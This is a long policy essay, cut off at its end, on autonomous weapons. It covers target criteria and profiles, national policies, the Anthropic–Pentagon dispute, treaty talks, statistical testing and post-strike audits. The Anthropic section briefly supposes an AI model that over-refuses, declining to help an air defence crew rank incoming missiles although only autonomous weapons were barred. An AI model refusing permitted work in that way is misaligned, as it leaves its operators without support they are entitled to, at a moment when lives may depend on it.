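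A small Pentagon office is planning the command and trying out a procurement process that connects operators, developers and manufacturers. This could help with the threshold problem by letting people who know the area talk to those who set the software. But the office is also meant to speed up testing and fielding, which would leave less time to notice when people writing a requirement have also decided a question about civilians.

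### Britain and France

British policy relies more on a general principle than the American system, which names the officials who must sign. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a policy paper from 2022, the Ministry of Defence ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". A person could provide this involvement by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its operating limits beforehand.

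Under the second option, setting the criteria is the human control, so that control depends heavily on whether the person who sets the limits understands the target profile. An officer who limits a weapon to "launchers, for two hours, in this area" has much less control than it seems if nobody has told them about the crane trucks.

In 2021, the French defence ethics committee rejected weapons that could change their own operating rules, particularly those on engaging targets, and act without any assessment by the military command. It accepted weapons with some autonomy if the command kept control of those rules.

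The French test is useful for systems that keep learning after deployment, because it concerns who may change the criteria. It would not catch a target profile that was too broad from the start, since a weapon with a badly chosen threshold may never change its rules. Under the American directive, senior officials review the original targeting logic and substantial changes to it, which partly addresses both problems. But the directive exempts many weapons, while the British principle has no similar list of exemptions.

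### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers can also set limits. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first to put a leading AI model on the government's classified networks. Its terms prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for mass surveillance of Americans. According to NDTV, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force.

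The Pentagon wanted to drop these restrictions. In January 2026, Hegseth directed that its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses the court's opinion to reconstruct what happened next. On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept the new term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

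Anthropic's restriction kept Claude out of a whole kind of weapon, whatever the weapon was meant to attack. Anthropic never tried to choose targets, but its refusal could still have affected what such a weapon matched to its target criteria, because anyone building one would have had to find another model, with its own errors.

#### What the courts decided

The Pentagon had acted under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains why the results differ. Under one law, a supply chain risk must involve sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that this did not describe a company enforcing its contract in good faith, and set the designation aside.

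The other law, from 2018, covers manipulation of a product by "any person". On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulating its design and operation. They had no reason to doubt that Anthropic meant well, but they said the law depended on "what Anthropic does, not why" (quoted in ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

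Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. The article also quotes Lin's finding that the government had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for its criticism.

Neither ruling depended on whether Claude could reliably select targets or whether a weapon that used it would be lawful. The Pentagon can continue removing Claude from its systems and can keep contractors from using it in defence work. The appeals ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. After the ruling, the company said it was considering seeking further review.

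#### Should a supplier have a veto?

Suppliers often know best how their products fail, which is one argument for letting them set limits. If the engineers know that their classifier flags nearly every bus of one local model as a target, they may be the only people with a good reason to refuse. If the supplier states the limit openly, the customer also loses little, because it can buy from someone else.

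Other safeguards may also be weak. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) took the Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic's terms as a clear sign that it was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion, since the directive's reviews still applied. But "any lawful use" leaves much undecided, because the law requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify a target without specifying where an engineer should set a threshold.

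The main argument against a veto is that voters can remove a government and courts can try a commander, but the public has no comparable power over a company's managers. Those managers may also change their minds for commercial reasons. Anthropic had already loosened its terms for national security customers before the dispute began. A military that uses models from five companies may also have to plan around five sets of limits.

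The Pentagon also worried about reliability. The appeals court accepted that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform tasks the department considered authorised. If a model refused a request during a battle, people could die.

This fear is most convincing when a company can switch off or change a system after delivery. NSPM-11 tells agencies to make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company can switch off or change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* points out that this prevents a company from withdrawing a deployed model even if the company has safety concerns. But the clause also has a clear benefit for target criteria, because an updated classifier may match different objects under the same label,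 and a supplier should not be able to make that change without telling anyone.

The fear is less convincing when a company declares a limit before the sale, because the military knows what it is not getting. The Pentagon could still reasonably reply that a limit learned in training is as hard to read as a learned target profile, so nobody can list in advance exactly which requests the model will refuse. For example, a contract might ban only autonomous weapons, but the model might also refuse to help an air defence crew rank incoming missiles. Testing or a separate model for military work could reduce this uncertainty.

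Suppliers seem to have a good case for refusing certain uses openly and in advance, but a poor one for keeping control after delivery. NSPM-11 doesn't clearly separate the two. It tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that show a repeated pattern of conduct inconsistent with its policies. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz) describes this as aimed at companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology. On that reading, a company that openly declared its limits every time could still lose its contracts, though agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year.

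### The international talks

A treaty could limit what political leaders may permit. In September 2026, the UN expert group on autonomous weapons agreed on elements for a possible instrument but did not decide whether it would be binding.

Drafts from 2024 and 2025 had asked states to limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation. Such limits on the target criteria would force someone to state what the weapon is for and where it may operate, which would make it easier to compare a target profile with that purpose. But a state could obey all of them and still use a threshold that produces many false matches. To address this, a rule would have to require tests of the profile in the conditions where forces will use it.

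In November, the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave the expert group a new mandate for 2027 and 2028. The group will continue developing an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028 it is to recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol to the convention.

States remain far apart on whether new binding rules are needed. More than 95 expressed support for a treaty during the November conference, according to Stop Killer Robots. A month earlier, in a UN General Assembly committee, 163 had backed a resolution calling for negotiations. Anews reported that the United States and Russia were among the military powers that opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Some governments think the existing law of war is enough.

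In a 2022 paper for the expert group, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, defined as those with all of several features, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. Most of the systems described so far can be stopped in some way, or run out of fuel or time, so the ban would hardly affect how anyone sets target criteria.

The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a protocol that nearly all others want. The General Assembly does not require consensus, and Stop Killer Robots has suggested moving the negotiations there if the expert group fails. A treaty negotiated there could come sooner and set stricter limits, but it would bind only states that joined it, and the military powers that opposed negotiations in November might stay out.

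## Checks before deployment

Before forces use a weapon that searches for missile launchers, somebody should check whether its target criteria are lawful, whether its target profile represents those criteria, and whether its software follows the profile. A weapon can pass any two of these checks and fail the third. In 2003, enemy missiles were lawful targets and the Patriot air-defence system's computer applied its missile profile as written, but the profile also fitted a Tornado aircraft descending towards its base. The fault was in the profile, so a lawyer reading the criteria or a programmer reading the code might not have found it.

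Each check has its own procedure:

| Question | Procedure | A fault it might find |
|---|---|---|
| Are the criteria lawful? | Weapons review | The criteria cover every lorry on a certain road |
| Does the profile represent the criteria? | Validation against realistic scenes | Crane trucks match the launcher profile |
| Does the system follow the profile? | Verification of the software | The weapon attacks at a score of 0.7 when the threshold is 0.8 |

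The British Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually known as JSP 936, distinguishes verification from validation. Verification checks whether engineers built the system correctly, and validation checks whether they built the right system.

Verification is harder for learned profiles than for written rules. Engineers normally trace each requirement to a detailed design and then to the code, but JSP 936 warns that with machine learning this tracing often fails at the detailed level. Engineers can still verify that the weapon applies its threshold and stays inside its search area. But no line of code defines a "launcher", so they have to show, mostly through tests, that the training method and the data together achieve the intent of the requirement.

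### The weapons review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Few autonomous weapons would be unlawful everywhere. The launcher weapon, for example, might be lawful in an empty desert but indiscriminate near a town full of crane trucks. A useful review would therefore often set conditions on where and how forces may use the weapon.

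To set those conditions, reviewers need to know everything the weapon matches as a target, including the crane trucks. Lawyers can look at the criteria before development starts, but they need the validation results to finish the review properly.

*The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that these reviews concern a weapon's effects and use, not its physical form. On this view, automatic target recognition software is a means of warfare whether it runs in a missile or a data centre, so a decision-support system like Lavender might need a review too. That seems right for software whose output largely determines whom an army attacks. The limits of the duty to review are less clear, since staff also plan attacks with maps and spreadsheets.

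Few states are known to conduct reviews, although more than 170 have joined the Protocol. *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) describes the procedures of nine states, using their answers to a questionnaire: the United States, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands. Other states may also review weapons, but nobody knows how many do because Article 36 doesn't oblige states to publish their reviews.

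The United States has not joined the Protocol and reviews weapons under its own policy. The US Department of Defense requires a legal review whenever its forces acquire or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. If the weapon also needs senior approval, lawyers complete a preliminary review before formal development and another before fielding.

### What the American directive requires in testing

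Directive 3000.09 also requires testing for every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, however the military buys it. Testers must use realistic conditions, including an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures, and look for unanticipated behaviour. If the weapon uses AI, they must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data.

The directive defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, so an attack caused by a false match counts even if the software worked perfectly. It also lists decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield among the causes of failure. A manufacturer therefore can't dismiss an attack on a crane truck by showing that the truck fit the target profile.

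The US Department of Defense requires tests to provide "sufficient confidence", to a standard that reflects how bad an unintended engagement would be. This flexibility makes sense for a directive that covers both torpedoes and small drones. But the directive sets no maximum error rate, so someone has to choose one for each weapon, preferably before the test results can influence the choice.

### A specimen test

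A test of the launcher weapon might include these scenes:

| Scene | Correct response | What an error would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers of type L from many angles, some partly hidden | Match | The profile is too narrow |
| Crane trucks, logging lorries and local buses | No match | The profile relies on a shape that civilian vehicles share |
| Ambulances and a hospital's generator lorry | No match | The weapon could attack protected objects |
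| A burnt-out launcher, and one whose crew are waving a white sheet | No attack | The profile ignores damage or surrender |
| Decoy launchers | No match | The profile relies on outward appearance |
| All of the above in rain, snow and dusk, and on farmland as well as desert | Same as in clear conditions | The classifier relies on light or background |

The weapon will probably fail the scene with the white sheet, because nothing in a launcher profile represents surrender. Testers should include the scene anyway, so that commanders learn they need another way to prevent attacks on surrendering troops, for instance by recalling the weapon when enemy units in the area start to give up.

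Testers should report the results for each kind of object separately. Suppose they show the weapon 9,900 cars and 100 crane trucks, and it wrongly identifies 40 of the crane trucks as targets but none of the cars. The overall error rate is 0.4%, but on a building site the weapon would attack two in five crane trucks.

The choice of pictures can also make a weapon seem better than it is. If engineers take training and test pictures from the same video, the classifier may do well because it was trained on the same backgrounds. The Ministry of Defence requires separate data for training, for the developers' own tests, and for verification by a separate team. It wants teams to collect the verification data separately where possible.

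JSP 936 also requires tests at the limits of the "operational design domain", the conditions the system was designed for. The system must still behave safely outside those limits. If the launcher weapon was not designed for thick fog, it does not have to find launchers there, but it should not fire.

A test needs extra pictures of rare objects, or it may hardly cover them. The extra pictures make launchers much more common in the test than in the field, so testers should report the error rates for launchers and for other vehicles separately, as well as the share of matches that were correct.

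### How many trials are enough?

If the requirement is fewer than 1 false match per 10,000 civilian vehicles, a test with no false matches must include about 30,000 civilian vehicles to show with 95% confidence that the weapon meets it. This assumes the vehicles are an independent, random sample of those the weapon would encounter in use.

If p is the chance of a false match for each vehicle, the chance of no errors in n independent trials is

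(1 − p)ⁿ

Testers usually want a weapon that fails the requirement to have at most a 5% chance of a clean result. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. For p = 1/10,000, n is about 30,000.

If a weapon makes no errors in n independent trials, its error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. So 300 error-free trials show only that the rate is below about 1%, and 3,000 show that it is below about 0.1%. "95% confidence" means that if the true rate were at or above the limit, a test with no errors would occur at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this particular weapon's error rate is below the limit.

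One error raises the bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the testers would need about 47,000 trials to support the same claim. A weapon that meets the requirement can also fail the test. If its true error rate is 1 in 100,000, ten times better than required, it still has a 26% chance of making at least one error in 30,000 trials. A weapon with a rate just below 1 in 10,000 would make about three errors on average and would rarely finish without one.

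Driving 30,000 vehicles past a sensor, one every five minutes for eight hours a day, would take 312 days. Recorded pictures are much quicker to use, but they make it easier to count the same evidence many times.

#### Dependent trials

Suppose the 30,000 trials are video frames of 300 vehicles, with 100 frames of each. If the weapon treats every frame of a vehicle the same way, the test has only 300 independent trials, and it shows only that the error rate is below 1%, not below 0.01%.

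Usually the frames are only partly alike. A rough correction is

effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of frames per vehicle and ρ measures how strongly results for the same vehicle go together, from 0 for independent results to 1 for identical ones. With 100 frames per vehicle and ρ = 0.5, the 30,000 frames are worth about 594 independent trials, which gives a bound of about 0.5%. A clean test contains no errors from which to estimate ρ, so testers have to estimate it in some other way, such as by comparing the classifier's scores from frame to frame.

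If engineers fix each error and rerun the test on the same pictures until the weapon passes, the result shows that they fixed those errors. It is much weaker evidence of how the weapon will handle vehicles that were not in the pictures.

#### Unfamiliar conditions

The 3/n rule covers only conditions like those in the test. Suppose all 30,000 trials took place in summer, without snow, and forces then use the weapon where 5% of the vehicles it encounters are in snow. If it wrongly matches 1% of the vehicles in snow and makes no other errors, its overall error rate is 5 in 10,000, five times the limit.

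Testers could require a clean result in every condition separately. With five kinds of terrain and three kinds of weather, that would take 450,000 trials. In practice they will have to decide which conditions matter most and tell commanders which ones they left out.

Testing is harder because an enemy can choose the conditions the weapon faces. Testers can play the enemy by painting vehicles and building decoys, and any way they find to fool the weapon is useful to know. If they find none in two weeks, that result can't be converted into an error rate, because a real enemy may have more time or better ideas.

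In November 2026 the ICRC again urged states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, according to Anews. Such a ban would have to account for weapons that can be predictable in the conditions their makers tested but unpredictable elsewhere.

### What simulation can add

A simulator can produce 30,000 scenes overnight, including dangerous ones such as soldiers surrendering beside a launcher. It can also change one thing at a time, such as the angle of the sun, so testers can see what causes an error.

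But a simulator test with no errors only puts an upper limit on the error rate in the simulator. The Ministry of Defence advises developers to validate synthetic data from the AI's perspective, because the AI may rely on features that people don't notice. A simulated crane truck can look perfect to a person and still lack the texture that makes the classifier mistake a real one for a launcher. Van Woerden and colleagues used grey dots for snow, a simple example of how simulated conditions differ from real ones.

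Testers can measure this gap by staging some scenes in both the simulator and the real world. If they stage 500 scenes and the weapon responds the same way in both versions of each, the 3/n rule lets them be confident that the two disagree in fewer than about 0.6% of such scenes. That limit is sixty times the 1 in 10,000 rate they are trying to show, so even with this comparison, a simulated result is weaker evidence than 30,000 real trials.

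Simulation is more useful for finding errors than for showing that there are none. If the weapon attacks a simulated ambulance at dusk, testers can park a real ambulance at dusk and see whether the same thing happens.

### Which changes need a new review?

A test describes the version that testers used, in the conditions they used. The US Department of Defense requires forces to collect data after the first operational tests, and to test later changes to make sure they haven't weakened critical safety features. For a new senior review, however, the change must be substantial. Four common changes affect the criteria and the profile differently:

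| Change | Target criteria | Target profile | Checks to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | Same | May change for any object | Validation and verification |
| Added class, such as fuel lorries | Broader | Broader | All three |
| Lower threshold | Same | Broader | Validation, and the legal review if it relied on the old error rate |
| New theatre | Same wording | Same, but different objects may fit it | Validation, and the legal conditions on use |

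Retraining a classifier to recognise launchers in snow may make it worse at rejecting buses. Such effects are easy to underestimate because the weapon's description stays the same. JSP 936 warns of "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses abilities it had before, and requires tests of both old and new behaviour when a system has learned from new data.

A new version can also make as many errors as the old one, but of a different kind. If the old version wrongly matched ten crane trucks in 100,000 vehicles and the new one wrongly matches ten ambulances, a lawyer may object much more strongly to the new version.

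If testers stored the classifier's score for each object, they can check a lower threshold without running the trials again. They only need to count the matches at the new threshold, which can be done in an afternoon, so urgency is not a good reason to skip the check.

Moving a weapon to a new theatre requires no change to its software, so engineers might not hear of the move. There it may encounter vehicles that were not in its tests, and the enemy may have changed too. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into use as its data, its setting or the enemy's behaviour changes.

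A practical way to decide whether an updated weapon needs another review would be to run the old and new versions on the same large collection of recorded scenes, and to require a review if they match different objects. This would cover retraining, added classes and lower thresholds without anyone having to decide whether a change is "substantial". A move to a new theatre should trigger a review separately, because both versions could behave identically on the old scenes. A change of camera or processor should also trigger one. JSP 936 requires developers to demonstrate satisfactory performance again after substantive changes to the system that hosts the AI.

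Before a weapon is fielded, American rules require officials to verify that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour soon after they discover it. That could save lives if the weapon starts attacking buses. But each correction produces a version that the earlier trials don't fully cover, and there might not be time during a war to run 30,000 new ones. The best available check may be a shorter test aimed at the buses, together with a rerun of the recorded scenes. Forces would then have to treat the weapon as less well tested than it was before.

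### Safety arguments and British policy

A long list of test results doesn't by itself show that a weapon is safe enough. Safety engineers often use an assurance case, a written argument that breaks one main claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. For the launcher weapon, the main claim might be "false matches are acceptably rare in the northern desert". It could rest on these claims:

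- The weapon wrongly matches fewer than 1 in 10,000 civilian vehicles (evidence: 30,000 clean trials).
- The test vehicles resemble those in the northern desert (evidence: a traffic survey).
- The weapon can't leave the area (evidence: tests of its navigation and its cut-off).

This format shows where evidence is missing. If nobody has done a traffic survey, the second claim has no support, and the 30,000 trials may be based on vehicles from somewhere else.

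*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes a similar approach for the American military. Its "assurance claims" combine evidence such as the origin of the training data and the results of cybersecurity tests. Teams first prepare the assurance, then establish it, and then maintain it while the system is in use.

Auditors may still disagree about whether an argument is good enough. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) reports on discussions about using such arguments to certify civilian machines. Objective criteria for accepting an argument were a problem, and auditors need deep expertise in both safety and data science. Suppliers may also want to hide parts of the argument to protect their intellectual property. For weapons, secrecy is another reason to hide parts of it.

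British policy uses safety cases within a wider system of approvals. Under JSP 936, officials rate the ethical risk of each use of AI by its likelihood and impact. The most serious risks go to the Ministry of Defence's second most senior civil servant or, exceptionally, to ministers. Moderate and minor risks stay with the organisation running the project.

The rating's weakness is that it measures the risk that would remain if the safeguards were in place and worked as intended. If a team rates the launcher weapon as a moderate risk because it has an excluded zone around a hospital, the team has assumed that the zone protects the patients, including any in ambulances outside it. A lower rating also means that fewer senior people will question that assumption. The ministry gives special attention to AI that applies force, which may partly make up for this.

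The Ministry of Defence also forbids teams to adopt AI where uncertainty about a system's behaviour presents too much risk. If a system in use operates outside acceptable limits, they must withdraw it until someone reviews it at the appropriate level. JSP 936 also lets teams argue that an AI system is no riskier than the people or technology it replaces. This is a reasonable standard if the team measures both, for example by showing pilots the same crane trucks as the weapon. Without that comparison, the team could easily assume that pilots are worse.

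The ministry has not yet put all of this into practice. The cover note describes the policy as in many respects an "ideal end state", because many of the tools it needs are still in development. Teams that can't meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan how to comply later. Every major part of the ministry has since appointed a senior officer responsible for these rules, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) is about the practical difficulty of applying them. Outsiders have trouble judging progress, partly because the second part of the policy, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, was not public when it was described in the AI Knowledge Tree, a discussion aid made with the ministry's scientists.

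### The case for speed

Checks take time, and forces waiting for a weapon may be in danger without it. Small drones are the clearest example of this danger. American military bases reported 230 drone incursions between September 2023 and September 2024, and about 420 over the same period a year later (Breaking Defense, 2026). These figures count sightings, not attacks, and the increase may reflect people getting better at noticing drones. But in January 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general considered the problem urgent enough to issue a formal warning, *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2026).

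On 28 September 2026, Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up approvals for counter-drone systems. According to ExecutiveGov, lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of receiving the required information. The armed services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. If tests show low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim or conditional approvals while the longer paperwork continues.

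The memorandum also treats delay itself as a risk. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*, reported that a counter-drone task force will store technical data and hazard assessments for all the services to use in safety reviews. This should save them from repeating each other's work, though a mistake in a shared assessment could spread to all of them.

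Hegseth issued a corrected version of his counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the new version removed references to a deputy general counsel who was to provide legal help and assist with reviews before fielding. Completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser. Officials must record any delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction". The Pentagon didn't immediately explain the correction. It may be purely administrative, but the legal adviser works for the organisation responsible for fielding the weapons quickly.

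Ten days seems reasonable for reading a good test report but is far too short to produce one, so much depends on what counts as "the required information". The lawyers can do their job in that time if the information includes how often the weapon mistakes birds, light aircraft and police drones for hostile drones. With only a description of the weapon and its intended targets, they will still finish on time but learn much less.

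Legal and safety reviews also matter more for these weapons than for many others, because the exemption for supervised base defences can let them skip senior approval, which leaves fewer people to notice a problem.

The rule against repeating safety reviews is partly circular. Officials need a new review only if a change creates new risk, but they may not know whether retraining has created any until somebody tests the new version. Comparing the old and new versions on recorded scenes first would solve much of this problem with little effort.

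An official who is unsure about a request will also find it easier to approve than to refuse. Officials who refuse have to sign an explanation and send it to the task force, and ExecutiveGov mentions no similar duty for those who approve. Asking for reasons is fair, because a refusal may leave a base undefended.

### The case for independent testing

People who build a weapon tend to test it against the situations they designed it for. An independent team is more likely to test it against things the builders didn't think of, such as a crane truck that the weapon might mistake for a target. The team also has less to lose if the weapon fails, whereas a manufacturer may lose a contract and a programme manager may miss a deadline.

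In the United States, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is responsible for much of this work, and the director's office is separate from the services that buy the weapons. Under Directive 3000.09, the office oversees test standards for autonomous weapons and approves the operational test plans of major programmes. It also evaluates whether the weapons it oversees have met the standards.

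In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, roughly half its previous staff, and to end its contractor support. He wrote in his memorandum that a review had found redundant functions that the law did not require. The services run most tests themselves, and a smaller office could concentrate on the most dangerous weapons, but the public version of the directive still gives the office the same duties. Testing learned target profiles also takes more expertise than testing older weapons did. Little public evidence yet shows how the cuts have affected tests of autonomous weapons.

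The inspector general offers another outside check. In April 2026 the DoD Office of Inspector General announced that it would evaluate how far the services had followed the counter-drone task force's guidance on testing, buying and using these systems. In June it announced the project again under a new title, *Evaluation of the Interoperability of DoW Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026). The evaluation might still examine testing, but the new title refers only to interoperability, which is whether systems work together.

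Interim approvals could satisfy both sides if they limit a weapon's use according to how much it has been tested. Suppose a counter-drone weapon has made no errors in 3,000 independent trials on birds and light aircraft, so its false match rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. At a base where the sensors track 50 such objects a day, that still allows up to one false match every 20 days on average. A commander might accept this for a weapon that fires a net over an empty range, but 3,000 trials would be far too few for one that fires missiles beside an airport.

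## Checks after deployment

Even 30,000 trials without an error cover only the vehicles and conditions that testers thought to include. Once forces use the weapon, its attacks can provide evidence about those the tests left out, but only if someone records and examines the attacks.

A compliance audit checks whether the system attacked only what its target profile, its threshold and the order allowed. A criteria audit checks whether the target criteria and the target profile were right.

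### One attack, two results

Suppose the launcher weapon is operating under the invented order. At 11:20 it finds a vehicle, gives it a score of 0.86 for "launcher", and fires. The vehicle is a crane truck on its way to repair a bridge, and the strike kills the driver.

The compliance auditors check the settings one by one and find that the weapon complied with all of them. The score was above the threshold of 0.8. The truck was inside the area and more than 500 metres from the hospital and the village. The attack took place before noon and was the second of the four allowed. The weapon had detected no civilians within 150 metres.

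The criteria auditors look further back and find that engineers had lowered the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 three weeks earlier, after commanders complained about missed launchers. They also find that all the tests took place in a desert without crane trucks. The attack fails this audit, although nothing malfunctioned and nobody disobeyed an order.

A weapon can also hit a valid target while breaking its instructions. If its time limit is noon and it destroys a real launcher at 12:04, the target criteria may be fine, but the weapon attacked after its time limit. A commander who is pleased with the result may not want to investigate, yet the same fault could kill people after a noon ceasefire has begun.

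After a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003, US Central Command reported that the battery's crew had followed procedures, while the British board of inquiry criticised the criteria the system used to identify missiles. A military will usually find it easier to check compliance than to review the criteria, because it already has a written standard to compare the attack with. The danger is that it checks only compliance and reports that the system "performed as designed", which can be true even when the criteria are flawed, as in the attack on the crane truck.

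### What an engagement record must hold

An engagement record is the stored data from which auditors can reconstruct an attack. To support both audits, it needs at least the following:

| Item | Use in a compliance audit | Use in a criteria audit |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the profile and model | Was this the approved version? | How did this version do in tests? |
| Sensor data | Does the same data give the same match again? | What would a person have seen? |
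| Match score | Was it above the threshold? | How often are matches with this score wrong? |
| Rejected candidates | Did the weapon skip anything it should have matched? | How close did other civilian vehicles come to matching? |
| The order in force | Did the weapon respect the area, time and limits? | Did the order suit the area? |
| Who authorised the attack | Did that person have the authority? | What did that person know about the weapon's errors? |
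| Every change to a threshold or class | Had the right people approved it? | Who widened the profile, and why? |

Records of rejected candidates are useful, though engineers may be tempted to leave them out because they take up a lot of storage and seem irrelevant when nothing happened to the candidates. Suppose the weapon had passed five other crane trucks that morning and scored them between 0.76 and 0.79. Those scores would show that all five had fallen just below the threshold, and that the sixth truck was not an unusual case.

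The list of changes should continue after the attack. If engineers put the threshold back to 0.9 the next day, anyone who tests the current software will find that it doesn't attack the truck. Auditors need the version that was running during the attack, and they can use the date of the correction to learn when somebody first thought the setting was wrong.

If a weapon keeps learning in use, its version number alone does not identify the model that was running during an attack. The ICRC warns that if machine learning changes how a weapon functions after activation, its user may be unable to explain what it did. Auditors would have the same trouble unless the weapon saved its model weights at the time of each attack.

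Some soldiers already want records like these for decision-support systems. A 2026 article in The Cove proposes that Australian units record every strike based on an AI recommendation, including the model used, its confidence, the evidence used to verify the target, and any warning about the training data. Units would set rules for how long to keep the records, and higher headquarters would review them together. The article says the Israeli military's procedures for using Lavender, even if they were adequate as the military claims, were "undocumented in a way that cannot withstand independent review".

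### What auditors can do with the records

Auditors can replay an attack by running the stored sensor data through the stored version of the software. If the score is 0.86 again, the record matches the software's output. Auditors can then change one setting at a time. A threshold of 0.9 would have spared the crane truck, but auditors should also test it on the other attacks. If it would have prevented 6 of 60 attacks on real launchers, the commander can expect it to prevent roughly one in ten such attacks in future. A replay can't show what the weapon would have found next if the higher threshold had made it fly on, because no sensor data exists from that flight.

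Matches that led to no attack are especially useful because the object is still there to examine. Suppose the weapon has made 400 such matches, and auditors pick 100 at random and identify the objects from later pictures or by sending someone to look. If 12 are crane trucks, about 12% of all 400 probably are too, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 20%. The auditors also have to find out why no attack followed, because if operators stopped the weapon whenever a match looked odd, these matches will contain more errors than the ones it attacked. Matches that the weapon made after using up its four attacks give a fairer comparison.

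Auditors can also track the weapon's match rate, which is the share of observed vehicles that it matches, by place and time. The record must therefore count all the vehicles the weapon observed, including those it didn't match. If the match rate doubles on the day of a software update, the update is a more likely cause than a sudden arrival of launchers. Weekly patterns can also reveal errors. Launcher crews work every day of the week, so if matches drop sharply every Friday in a country where builders rest on Fridays, the weapon is probably matching builders' vehicles.

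These checks don't show who died, so auditors can also compare the times and places of recorded attacks with casualty reports from hospitals, journalists and human rights groups. A match is a good reason to replay the record of that attack. If no attack matches, the report may concern someone else's weapon, or a record may be missing.

### Gaps in the evidence

A loitering munition that hits its target destroys its own computer. Headquarters can save the software version, the order and the change history before launch, but the munition produces its pictures and scores only in flight. It could transmit a last picture and a few numbers before impact, which takes far less radio capacity than video, but jamming may block even that. The surviving records will then come mostly from attacks with a good radio link and from munitions that found no target, and those may not be typical.

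Auditors also often don't know what the weapon hit, because the explosion destroys much of the evidence and the enemy may control the site. If auditors have only the blurred image that the classifier scored, they may make the same mistake it did and count a crane truck as a launcher.

Militaries that rely on their own information have also counted far too few civilian deaths. For *The Uncounted* (2017), a New York Times Magazine investigation, Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq by the American-led coalition against Islamic State. In the areas they surveyed systematically, one strike in five had killed civilians. That is 31 times the rate in the coalition's own figures, which recorded civilian deaths in 89 of more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq, or about one in 157.

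Khan and Gopal surveyed only a few areas around Mosul, so the rate for the whole campaign may have been lower. But it would have had to be far lower to match the coalition's rate. The coalition judged most reports from its own logs and aerial video, without visiting the site. Aerial video can show a collapsed roof without showing who was under it. A weapon with many false matches will look excellent if auditors treat such a military count as the truth.

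Two incomplete lists can give a rough idea of how much both have missed. If the military lists n₁ incidents, an outside group lists n₂, and m appear on both lists, then

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose the military has recorded 40 incidents, the outside group has recorded 100, and 20 are on both lists. The outside group has found half of the military's incidents, so it has probably found about half of all incidents. That makes the total about 200, although the two lists together contain only 120. This estimate assumes that the lists are independent. In practice, both sides are more likely to hear about large incidents, so the true total is higher than 200.

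### The strike on the school in Minab

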